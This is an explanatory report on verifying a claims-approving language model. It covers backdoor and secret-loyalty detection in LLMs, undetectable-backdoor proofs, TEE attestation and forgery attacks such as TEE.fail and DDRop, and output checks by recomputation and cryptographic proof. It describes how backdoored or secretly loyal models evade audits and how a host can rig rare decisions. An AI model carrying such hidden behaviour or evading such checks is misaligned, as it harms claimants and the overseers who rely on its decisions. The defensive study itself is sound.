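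There is some evidence that different backdoors work in similar ways inside a model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) identified five internal features in Qwen3-8B that recurred across backdoors with different triggers and purposes. Suppressing one of these features cut a backdoor's success by 96%, even though they hadn't used that backdoor to find the feature. For a version planted by editing the weights directly, the largest reduction from suppressing any of the five was only 42%. This weaker result is a concern because direct edits are among the easiest attacks for someone with access to the model file.

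Before approval, these methods have nothing to detect unless the testers happen to include the trigger. The insurer's past claims probably don't contain it, because the garages had no reason to put a special phrase on their invoices before the model went live. The methods are more useful as monitors once the model is running, when the false-alarm rate matters. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an existing monitor, Watch the Weights, that stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal ones. At 10,000 claims a day, a 1% rate would give the insurer about 100 false alarms for every 10 rigged claims.

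Ideally, the insurer would start from the decision it fears and work back to the trigger that causes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that carry meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can in principle build a backdoor that defeats every practical test. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this for two situations in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

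If the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any model with digital signatures. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key, and changes its answer if it does. A tester without the key can't forge a signature, so they have no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist. It doesn't cover a tester who has the weights and might notice the signature check.

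The result for testers who have everything, including the weights and the training data, is narrower. It applies to certain simple models in which part of the network consists of random numbers. The attacker picks those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and telling them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Large language models don't work this way, and the result doesn't show that someone could plant such a backdoor in one by poisoning its training data. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to deep networks and language models, but their construction assumes that the model's owner obfuscates the network, which means using cryptography to conceal how it works.

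The theorem rules out a test that is guaranteed to find every backdoor. A test may still find the backdoors that people actually plant, so the 36 detections out of 41 by Microsoft's scanner are consistent with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without detecting it, which Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) showed how to do in some cases. Their method sends the model many randomised variants of an input, none of which is likely to contain the trigger, and combines the answers. Their proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a nearly linear one, and there is no evidence that decisions about repair bills do.

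The insurer could still use the idea informally. If separate software extracted the parts, prices and labour hours from each invoice and passed only those to the model, a secret phrase on the invoice would never reach it. This would not stop a backdoor triggered by an unusual combination of prices.

### Auditing for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is harder to search for than a fixed trigger, because neither the condition that activates it nor the resulting behaviour has to be a specific string of words. Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, up to 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. It did so at most 1% of the time when the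 views would have helped a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models as an outsider would, without looking at the weights. They used five techniques, which included asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the beginning of an incriminating answer for it to complete. They collected 30 replies for each technique and model. They repeated the audit on models whose training data contained much less poison, about 3% to 12.5%.

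| What the auditor knows | Detection rate, main models | Detection rate, diluted poison |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also when this loyalty activates | 0% | 0% |
| Also whom it favours, but not when it activates | 0–17% | 0–3% |

Knowing whom the model favours helped more than knowing when the loyalty activates, but even the best result, 17% from direct questioning of the medium-sized model, would be easy to miss. An automated auditing agent did no better without the politician's name. Given both the name and the activating condition, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. It also drew out similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with an unmodified copy of the smallest model, so an auditor without a clean copy for comparison could have mistaken a clean model for a compromised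 one.

These figures suggest that an organisation that can only talk to a model is unlikely to find a narrow loyalty before approving it. There is still a reasonable case that the problem is tractable, based partly on the same experiments. A loyalty has to get into the model somehow, and the developer can inspect the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. A sample of 100 should contain about 12 poisoned conversations in the first case and three in the second, so Haiku missed more than half. But finding one is enough to start an investigation, and a developer can screen far more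 than 100 conversations.

The audits also left out every method that uses the weights. Classifiers that use activations have detected sleeper agents, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that such methods may succeed where theirs failed. The loyalty was expensive to plant and somewhat unreliable, which limits who could do it well, but a better-funded attacker could probably improve on both.

Data screening is the strongest of these arguments, but it mainly helps the developer. The insurer rarely sees the training data of a model it downloads, so it would have to take the supplier's word that someone had checked it. Lamerton and Roger also cite work on training data that looks harmless but passes on a hidden trait, and screening could miss such data entirely.

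The insurer has one advantage over a general auditor, which is a list of everyone who could profit. Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor can test each possible beneficiary under each possible activating condition and compare the results. Suppose the insurer deals with 2,000 garages. It could submit the same 20 inflated repair bills, all of which the model should reject, under every garage's name. That would make 40,000 test claims, or four days' normal workload. If a clean model wrongly approves 2% of such bills, an ordinary garage would usually get none or one of its 20 approved. A garage that the model favoured 70% of the time would get about 14 approved.

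That works if the garage's name alone activates the loyalty. If the model also requires a certain phrase on the invoice, and the insurer can think of 50 candidates, the same test takes 2 million claims, or 200 days' workload. It still finds nothing if the real phrase isn't among the 50.

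## Attesting the hardware and software that run the model

When a hosting company runs the insurer's model, remote attestation lets the insurer get evidence from the server's chips as well as from the company's staff. The chips measure the software that has started and sign the result with keys that the staff can't normally read. Attestation protects well against an intruder who has broken into the server over a network, but much less well against whoever owns the server. Researchers have forged the signed reports several times since October 2025, in one case with parts that cost $159.

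### The steps of an attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer that can sign a report of the software loaded in it. In a data centre, it usually holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can normally read all of their memory. But with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.

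Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes NVIDIA's confidential mode, which encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU and between GPUs.

An attestation then has six steps:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it. The result is the launch measurement.
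2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and measures its own firmware and settings.
3. The insurer's checking software, the verifier, sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the launch measurement and the random number, and the GPU signs a report about itself.
5. The verifier checks both signatures against the chipmakers' certificates, makes sure the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
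6. If everything matches, the insurer releases the key to an encrypted model or starts sending claims.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as

σ = Sign(Hash(*code*), *nonce*),

where the nonce is the random number and the hardware protects the signing key. Without the nonce, the host could record a report from an honest machine on Monday and present it again on Friday, after replacing the software.

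*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of signing on Intel machines. The processor first produces a report that only the same processor can check. A small Intel program in its own protected area then checks that report and issues a signed version that outsiders can verify. The signature traces back to a secret key that Intel certifies for that machine, so anyone who steals the key can forge reports.

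The insurer needs to get the expected measurement from a source it trusts. If the hosting company both builds the virtual machine and supplies the expected measurement, a match shows only that the company is running the software it chose. The insurer should build the software image itself, or have its reviewers rebuild it from source code and confirm that the measurement is the same.

Withholding a key until attestation succeeds is a good way to protect a secret model. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's explanation, contrasts this with an ordinary key service, which releases secrets based on an identity assigned by the cluster's management software. But if the insurer's model is public, a bribed employee at the hosting company can download another copy and alter it without the key. The insurer therefore also has to encrypt the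 claims so that only the attested virtual machine can read them.

### Making the report cover the weights

A launch measurement often leaves out the model's weights. It covers the software that starts with the virtual machine, but a large set of weights, such as 50 gigabytes, usually sits on a separate disk and loads later. Two servers with different weights can therefore have identical measurements.

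One solution is to build the signature check and the insurer's public key into the measured software, so that it loads only folders the insurer has signed. A host that removed the check would change the launch measurement. An old model that the insurer once signed would still load. Building in the hash of the one approved version is safer, but each new model then needs a new software image and a new expected measurement.

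Alternatively, the software can hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in a field of the report that Intel reserves for the user's own data. Chantasantitam and colleagues use this field to cover a whole operation. In simplified form, with ∥ again meaning that two pieces of data are joined end to end,

*report data* = Hash(*operation* ∥ *weights* ∥ *input* ∥ *output* ∥ *nonce* ∥ *GPU report*).

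A signed report with these contents ties one output to one model and one input. Other people can verify it later without contacting the server, so the insurer could keep it in the decision record. Until now, the insurer has had to rely on the hosting company's statement of the model's hash. The input has to include the system prompt and sampling settings, or an attacker could change them without affecting the report.

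This is an example of property attestation, in which a verifier gets evidence of a fact about a model without necessarily seeing the model or its data. The same framework can attest that a model got a certain score on a test, or that a quantized file came from particular weights. That would help with GGUF files, because their publishers rarely disclose enough for others to reproduce them. A publisher who quantized a model inside a TEE could give users a signed report linking the original weights to the quantized file.

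The framework could also help check the work of the contractor who fine-tunes a model on the insurer's claims. The host could alter the training examples on disk at any time, so the framework hashes each one as it enters protected memory. Training software usually reads examples in random order, so the framework uses a type of hash that gives the same result in any order. The insurer could then confirm that the contractor trained on exactly the dataset the insurer's staff had screened for poisoned examples.

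Chantasantitam and colleagues built the framework on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, where it added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. They also verified the protocol with a formal proof tool, assuming no physical attacks on the hardware and no side-channel attacks, which use indirect clues such as timing.

### Tying the report to a connection and a decision

A genuine report is little use if it comes from a different machine than the one deciding the claims. Suppose the bribed employee keeps one unaltered server and forwards every attestation request to it, while sending the claims from certain garages to an altered copy. The verifier would get a valid report every time. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes the general problem that a server's identity and its attestation can both be valid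 but belong to different machines.

The usual remedy builds on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The virtual machine creates the secret key for its connections inside protected memory and puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in its attestation report. The insurer then encrypts its claims for that key only, so the employee can't read them or tell which ones come from the right garages. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes an early design of this kind.

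Decisions need similar protection on the way back, since someone could change "reject" to "approve" after the answer leaves the TEE. Producing a full attestation report for each claim would require one about every nine seconds. It takes less work for the virtual machine to create a second key when it starts, include the public half in its report, and sign every decision with the secret half. The insurer's payment system can then refuse to pay any claim whose decision lacks a valid signature. Duddu and He's system can also batch operations to make attestation more efficient.

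### The cost on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slows a server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and then off, using the same disks and GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs, well-configured software | About 1.5% |
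| Answering requests on eight GPUs, well-configured software | About 3% |
| Answering requests with unsuitable software settings, or giving short answers to long inputs | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

With confidential computing on, the GPU still calculates at nearly full speed, and the slowdown comes from communication. Each piece of work the processor submits to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test that imitated a model writing text, each step involved 181 submissions and took 2.4 times as long as it did with confidential computing off. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one piece, the slowdown was 4%. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds a separate delay, which grows with the number of GPUs the model runs on.

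The insurer's workload looks like one of the high-overhead cases, because its model reads long documents and writes short decisions. When a model is spread over several GPUs, most of the overhead comes from the data they exchange while processing the input. A 50-gigabyte model fits on a single B200, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the insurer could avoid that exchange.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or how much longer a confidential virtual machine takes to start. NVIDIA has reported similarly small performance losses, but it has the same commercial interest. Still, the comparison was well controlled, and even a 40% performance loss might be acceptable for a company that decides only 10,000 claims a day.

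The insurer must also decide which firmware versions to accept, how often to ask for a new report, and whether to require optional protections that slow the machine or limit the choice of hardware. It should reject any virtual machine with debugging turned on, because debugging lets the host read the memory. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, recommends a strict policy that checks every available field in the report.

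### Attacks since October 2025

Some of the attacks below only leak data. Those that forge an attestation report are a greater threat to the insurer because they would let an altered model pass as the approved one.

| Attack | Access it needs | What it forges or leaks | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to the memory and control of the operating system | Leaks Intel keys that can sign any report, and signing keys from AMD virtual machines | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
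| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief physical visit and control of the host's software | Forges launch measurements on Intel TDX, and can expose other virtual machines' memory | Intel and AMD had already put attacks on the memory connection out of scope |
| Mior, autumn 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Forges AMD reports, and reads and changes memory | AMD is issuing firmware fixes |
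| Skyfall, autumn 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Leaks data from AMD virtual machines, including a disk-encryption key | AMD is issuing microcode and firmware fixes |
| Relay weakness, March 2026 | The temporary secret key of an attested connection | Passes off one machine's report as another's | Makers of affected software have issued advisories |

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) uses a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes. The researchers took keys from Intel machines with fully up-to-date security status, so a verifier that required the latest firmware would still have accepted attestations forged with those keys.

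With a stolen key, the researchers could sign reports for any computer, including one with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as coming from their own. In one demonstration, they ran the front end of a language model outside any TEE, and it still passed attestation. A dishonest host could do the same to the insurer, sending a valid report with every decision made by an altered model.

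Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so these processors will always have the weakness.

Current server processors encrypt their memory but can't confirm that the data they read back is the latest version, so an attacker can make them keep using old data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used this weakness to give a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one. An Intel processor then signed a valid report for the malicious machine. In TDX's default mode, the attack could also turn on debugging in someone else's virtual machine and copy its memory. Intel's stronger optional mode protects other customers' virtual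 machines but doesn't prevent the forgery. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack of its kind to alter data on the DDR5 memory in today's cloud servers, as earlier ones could only observe it.

The Mior attack needs no physical tampering, and *Mior* (2026) calls it software-only, but it does require control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts on one recent AMD processor. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. They think two older generations of chips may be vulnerable too, but haven't tested them.

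AMD's threat model assumes that the BIOS may be malicious, so Mior is the kind of attack SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to send server makers another in December. The insurer has to wait for its server's manufacturer to release that second update and for the host to install it. More flaws may follow, since some of the same researchers had already broken the start-up stage of SEV-SNP twice, once with an attack called Fabricked. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that Fabricked forged reports with a 100% success rate. The fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior.

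*Skyfall* recovered a disk-encryption key without forging anything. The test machine had been modified to make the key easier to catch, though the paper reports that a real attacker could manage without the modification. Someone with that key could rewrite the encrypted model files on the disk, so the software should still check the files' hashes when it loads them. On Intel machines, *TDXRay* demonstrates that a malicious cloud operator can learn about protected workloads from their side effects on shared hardware. Intel's threat model explicitly excludes this kind of attack.

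The relay weakness affects the link between an attestation report and a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of making that link. None stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine report from a legitimate server while the client encrypted its data for a malicious server. Affected products include Contrast, a confidential-computing system from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Sardar notes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an extensive outside security review of Meta's system had missed the problem.

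The attacker first needs the temporary secret key of an attested connection. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, getting it takes physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* disputes headlines about a broken "core trust mechanism" and argues that the flaw is in one way of linking attestation to a connection. Anjuna sells a design that it says avoids the flaw, but the access requirement supports its view that the flaw is narrow. An attacker who can extract keys from a TEE can also use other attacks, including some of those above.

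Sardar proposes exchanging the attestation after the two sides set up the connection, instead of during the setup. Users also need to update affected products, such as the versions of Contrast identified in OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). *TEE Anchor* (2026) suggests that an organisation vouch for the machines it owns, so that a client can refuse reports from any other machine.

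### Protection from intruders and from owners

A remote intruder can't insert a device next to a server's memory and, if the firmware is up to date, would need a new flaw to forge an attestation report. The server's owner, however, can open the case, delay firmware updates and control the BIOS. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that technicians, people who handle servers in transit, and governments with legal powers might also get the brief access that DDRop needs.

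This is awkward for the many buyers who want attestation because they don't trust the host. Chuang and colleagues point out that the chipmakers designed these products for data centres whose operators provide physical security, whereas many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator at all. A few weeks before TEE.fail, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, described the technology in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) as a significant extra layer of defence, but one with known vulnerabilities and no security certifications.

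Attestation is most useful when one company runs the software and another owns the machines. Suppose the hosting company rents its servers from a large cloud provider. The bribed employee can change the software but can't get into the cloud provider's building to carry out the physical attacks. The insurer would still need evidence that the server is in that building, because a key stolen from one Intel machine can sign reports for a computer anywhere. The insurer could verify the server's location or accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure places, as Chuang and colleagues describe. Neither method helps much if the cloud provider is the suspect, since its machines would be on the list.

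If the insurer owns the servers, attestation protects against outsiders and remote administrators, but the insurer's own technicians have physical access that could let them defeat it. Cryptographic proofs of a model's output would remove the need to trust any of these people, but would require far more computation.

### What an attested model can still do wrong

Attestation can't detect a backdoor, a secret loyalty or an ordinary mistake in the model that the insurer approved. The TEE also makes a backdoored model harder for anyone else to interfere with.

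Attestation also does not show that the claim documents are genuine. A garage can inflate an invoice, and an employee of the insurer can edit one before it reaches the server.

Running a model in a TEE doesn't stop it from revealing confidential information in its answers, as Duddu and He point out. If the insurer's model reads other people's claims for comparison, it might repeat their medical details in a letter to another customer.

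The launch measurement describes the software only as it was when the virtual machine started. If an attacker uses a malicious invoice to exploit a flaw in the approved software and take control of it an hour later, the next report will still contain the same launch measurement. Restarting the virtual machine every night would remove malicious code that exists only in its memory, but the attacker could get back in with the same invoice until someone fixes the flaw.

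## Checking a single output by recomputation or cryptographic proof

Attestation still requires the insurer to trust the chipmaker and everyone who can open the server. The insurer can also check a decision directly by running the same claim through a reference model, a trusted copy of the approved model on its own machine, and comparing the answers. Or it can require the hosting company to supply a cryptographic proof that particular weights produced the answer. Recomputation takes little computing but requires access to the weights. Checking a proof doesn't require the weights, but producing one with the leading systems of 2026 still takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as producing the answer.

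### Why the same model gives different numbers

Rerunning a claim to check the model's output often produces different text, even when nothing is wrong. Computers store a model's internal numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

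The order in which GPUs add numbers can change the last digit of a result. That order depends on the type of GPU, the software, the number of GPUs sharing the model and how busy the server is, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). A difference in the last digit usually has no effect on the output. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from different text. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers when it ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same software, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

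Special software can make repeated runs give identical results on one type of machine. If the host and the insurer both use it on that type of machine, the insurer only has to check that the two outputs are equal. But many hosts use several kinds of GPU and their own optimised software, so their insurers need a test that tolerates rounding differences and still detects tampering.

### Fixing the seed and scoring the tokens

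At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In a common sampling method, the software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it exactly. Rounding in the logits is then the only legitimate reason for a recomputed token to differ from the original. With a shared seed, Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched, and where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were possible.

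Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how large the remaining disagreements are:

1. The host returns an answer produced with a known seed.
2. The insurer feeds the claim and the complete answer to the reference model, which computes the logits for every position in one pass.
3. At each position, the insurer adds the noise from the seed and finds the token the reference model would have picked.
4. It calculates how far the host's token fell short of that one.

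If *t*\* is the host's token and *t̂* is the reference model's, the score is

δ = (ℓ[*t̂*] + *T*·*g*[*t̂*]) − (ℓ[*t*\*] + *T*·*g*[*t*\*]),

where ℓ is the logit, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. The score is zero when the tokens match. The method caps very large scores, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest.

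Suppose the reference model gives "approve" a logit of 3.0 and "reject" 2.4, the noise adds 0.2 to "approve" and 1.1 to "reject", and the temperature is 1. The totals are 3.2 and 3.5, so the approved model would have rejected the claim. If the host returned "approve", the score is the difference between the totals, 0.3. If machines running the approved model rarely differ by more than 0.05, rounding is unlikely to explain the result.

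The insurer should choose the seed, because a host that chose it could keep trying seeds until the approved model gave the decision the host wanted. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the insurer doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a host could behave honestly only on temperature-zero requests, which a customer might use just for testing. Claims decisions don't need random variety, so the insurer could run every claim at temperature zero, and the host would then have no other requests to cheat on.

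The tests used three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and about a million tokens for each configuration. The score was AUC, also called AUROC, computed only over thresholds with a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. Token-DiFR detected a model quantized to four bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took more text to detect reliably, usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the host stored the model's working memory of the conversation in eight bits.

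Differences in hardware made small changes harder to detect. When the honest runs of the 30-billion-weight model came from two types of GPU, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0. It could do so when the verifier and the host used the same type of GPU and the same software.

The experiment closest to the insurer's problem simulated a rare bug. On 1% of tokens, the software picked uniformly at random from either the model's top two or its top 32 tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions in the smaller Llama model. In the 30-billion-weight model, the average score missed the top-two version, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected it.

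The attacker in the insurer's case changes only one decision in a thousand, so an average over a day's output would hide the attack. Karvonen and colleagues note that at batch sizes of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the method verifies the batch as a whole, not each answer. The insurer should therefore score each claim separately and look at the largest gap in the answer, especially at the word that states the decision.

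An explanation written before the decision complicates this check, because the reference model scores the decision after reading the host's explanation. If an altered copy has just written three sentences saying that the labour hours were reasonable, the reference model may well also give "approve" a high probability. The large gaps would then be earlier, where the explanation departed from what the approved model would have written. The insurer can also have the reference model write its own answer from scratch and compare only the decisions.

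Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used the same kind of score against a different attack, in which someone who controls a server smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in the model's choice of words. For the 30-billion-weight model, the check slowed the theft more than 200-fold, which suggests how little freedom a fixed seed leaves in choosing words. They also recommend running the check on a separate server with its own hardware and software, so that someone who breaks into the main server can't also tamper with the check.

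### Comparing internal values

When the host's token matches the reference model's, Token-DiFR gives no information about how the host computed it. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the models' activations, which can differ slightly even when the tokens match. A modern model has at least 4,096 activations per token at the point of comparison, too many to send with every answer, so the host compresses them.

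The host and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix *P*, which turns the long list of activations *a* into a short one, often of 2 to 32 numbers. The host sends *Pa* with its answer. The verifier computes its own activations *â* and measures the distance

*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖.

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations usually stays large after compression. Karvonen and colleagues detected four-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from just two tokens. Their method sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprinting schemes. It doesn't require a shared sampling seed, but the host must change its software to record the fingerprints.

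Activation fingerprints are strong evidence of which model processed a text, but they don't show who wrote it. A bribed employee could type "approve", run the authorized model over that answer and send fingerprints that pass the check. The method suits a customer who suspects the host of saving money by using a cheaper model, because faking the fingerprints requires running the expensive model anyway. An insurer worried about rigged decisions also needs the token scores.

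### The insurer's spot check

Suppose the insurer reruns a random 1% of its decisions, or 100 a day. Each altered decision then has a 99% chance of escaping, and the chance of catching at least one of the day's 10 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The insurer has an even chance of catching the attack within a week. Over 30 days there are 300 altered decisions, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

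| Share of decisions rerun | Reruns per day | Chance of catching the attack on a given day | Days until the chance reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 300 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.6% | 30 |
| 5% | 500 | 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 65% | 3 |

The human auditors have to distinguish rigged claims from ordinary errors. A rerun has much less noise because the reference model makes the same ordinary errors as the approved model on the host's server, so a single mismatch with a large score is enough to start an investigation.

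Some of the approved model's decisions will still flip because of rounding. If one in a thousand did, 100 reruns a day would produce a false alarm about every ten days. Most of these would be near-ties with small scores, and the insurer could settle many of them by repeating the run on the host's type of GPU. An attacker could exploit this tolerance by changing decisions only on claims where the approved model's output is nearly tied, but then it couldn't get a grossly inflated bill approved.

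The arithmetic holds only if the host can't predict which claims the insurer will rerun, so the insurer should choose them after it has received the decisions. The insurer also has to keep the claim documents, prompt, settings and seed until it reruns the claims, because the hashes in the decision record can confirm that these are the originals but can't be used to rerun a claim.

The reruns should use the approved prompt and settings, not the ones the host reports using. They will then also expose the contractor who added a sentence about certain garages, because the reference model's prompt won't contain that sentence.

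One hundred reruns a day is one every 14 minutes, which a single server can manage. The reference model doesn't have to generate the answer token by token, and Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of ordinary generation. The insurer would save less than that, because its model mostly reads long documents and writes short decisions. Rerunning every claim would take nearly as much computing as deciding them all, so an insurer with that capacity could decide the claims itself, without the host.

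### What a cryptographic proof states

A customer of a closed-weight model cannot run a reference copy, because the supplier keeps the weights secret. The customer can send test questions instead, but a host that recognises them can answer them with the right model and use another for real claims. *Trust from afar* argues that no statistical test alone can rule out this kind of switching, and proposes tying each response to one model with a proof.

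The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, a commitment is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, but its structure lets the provider prove facts about the weights later. For each answer, the provider then proves a statement of the form

there are weights *W* such that Commit(*W*) = *C* and *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) = *y*.

Here *C* is the published commitment, *F* is the model's architecture (the fixed sequence of calculations that uses the weights), *x* is the input, *r* is the seed and *y* is the answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights.

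Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it, which is why such proofs are possible. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. To check the claim that *Y* = *WX*, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *v* and test whether

*Yv* = *W*(*Xv*).

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while Freivalds' check, named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic uses a range of about two billion values, a wrong product *Y* passes the check with a probability of at most about one in two billion. The verifier still needs the weight matrix *W* to run the check. Proof systems instead have the provider reveal one random combination of the weights, with evidence that it agrees with the commitment.

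These proofs work with exact whole numbers, whereas models normally run on rounded decimals whose results vary between machines. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with an integer version. Lim and Yong point out in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) that a proof for the integer version is no evidence that the original model ran. The host would therefore have to decide claims with the integer version, and the insurer's reviewers would have to test that version before approving it, just as they would a quantized file.

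The substitution also reduces accuracy somewhat. In Lim and Yong's tests, the integer version's top-ranked token matched the original's about 85% of the time. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 86.3% for a different system and model. The loss is probably smaller than it sounds, since many of the disagreements may be between near-synonyms. On two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Nobody has reported how often the substitution would change a decision on a claim.

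### Proving a random part of the computation

Proving every step for a large model takes a lot of computation, so Lim and Yong's method, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, has the host prove only a sample. It divides the computation into consecutive chunks, 163 of them for Llama-2-70B. The host commits to all the values that pass from one chunk to the next before the verifier draws the chunks to check. The host must also prove the first and last chunks every time, since they connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

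If *M* chunks are available for sampling, *b* of them are false and the verifier draws *s*, the chance of catching the host is

1 − C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. In the 70-billion-weight test, the verifier drew 3 chunks from 161, so it would catch a single false one with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%.

One false chunk could be enough to rig a claim. Halfway through the computation, the host could replace the model's internal values with those from a claim the model approves, then do the rest honestly. If the insurer demanded such a proof for every claim, it would have about a 17% chance of catching at least one of the day's 10 rigged decisions, somewhat better than by rerunning 1% of claims. But at the measured 1,259 seconds per proof, the host would need about 146 large servers running around the clock.

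Two features make the method more useful than this comparison suggests. The verifier can later demand proofs of more chunks, or all of them, under the same commitments, which would help with a claim already under suspicion. The host can also pack several requests into one proof. With the small model TinyLlama, proving 12 requests together took 6.5 times less time than proving them separately would have. But the packed requests share one random draw, so they don't count as 12 independent checks.

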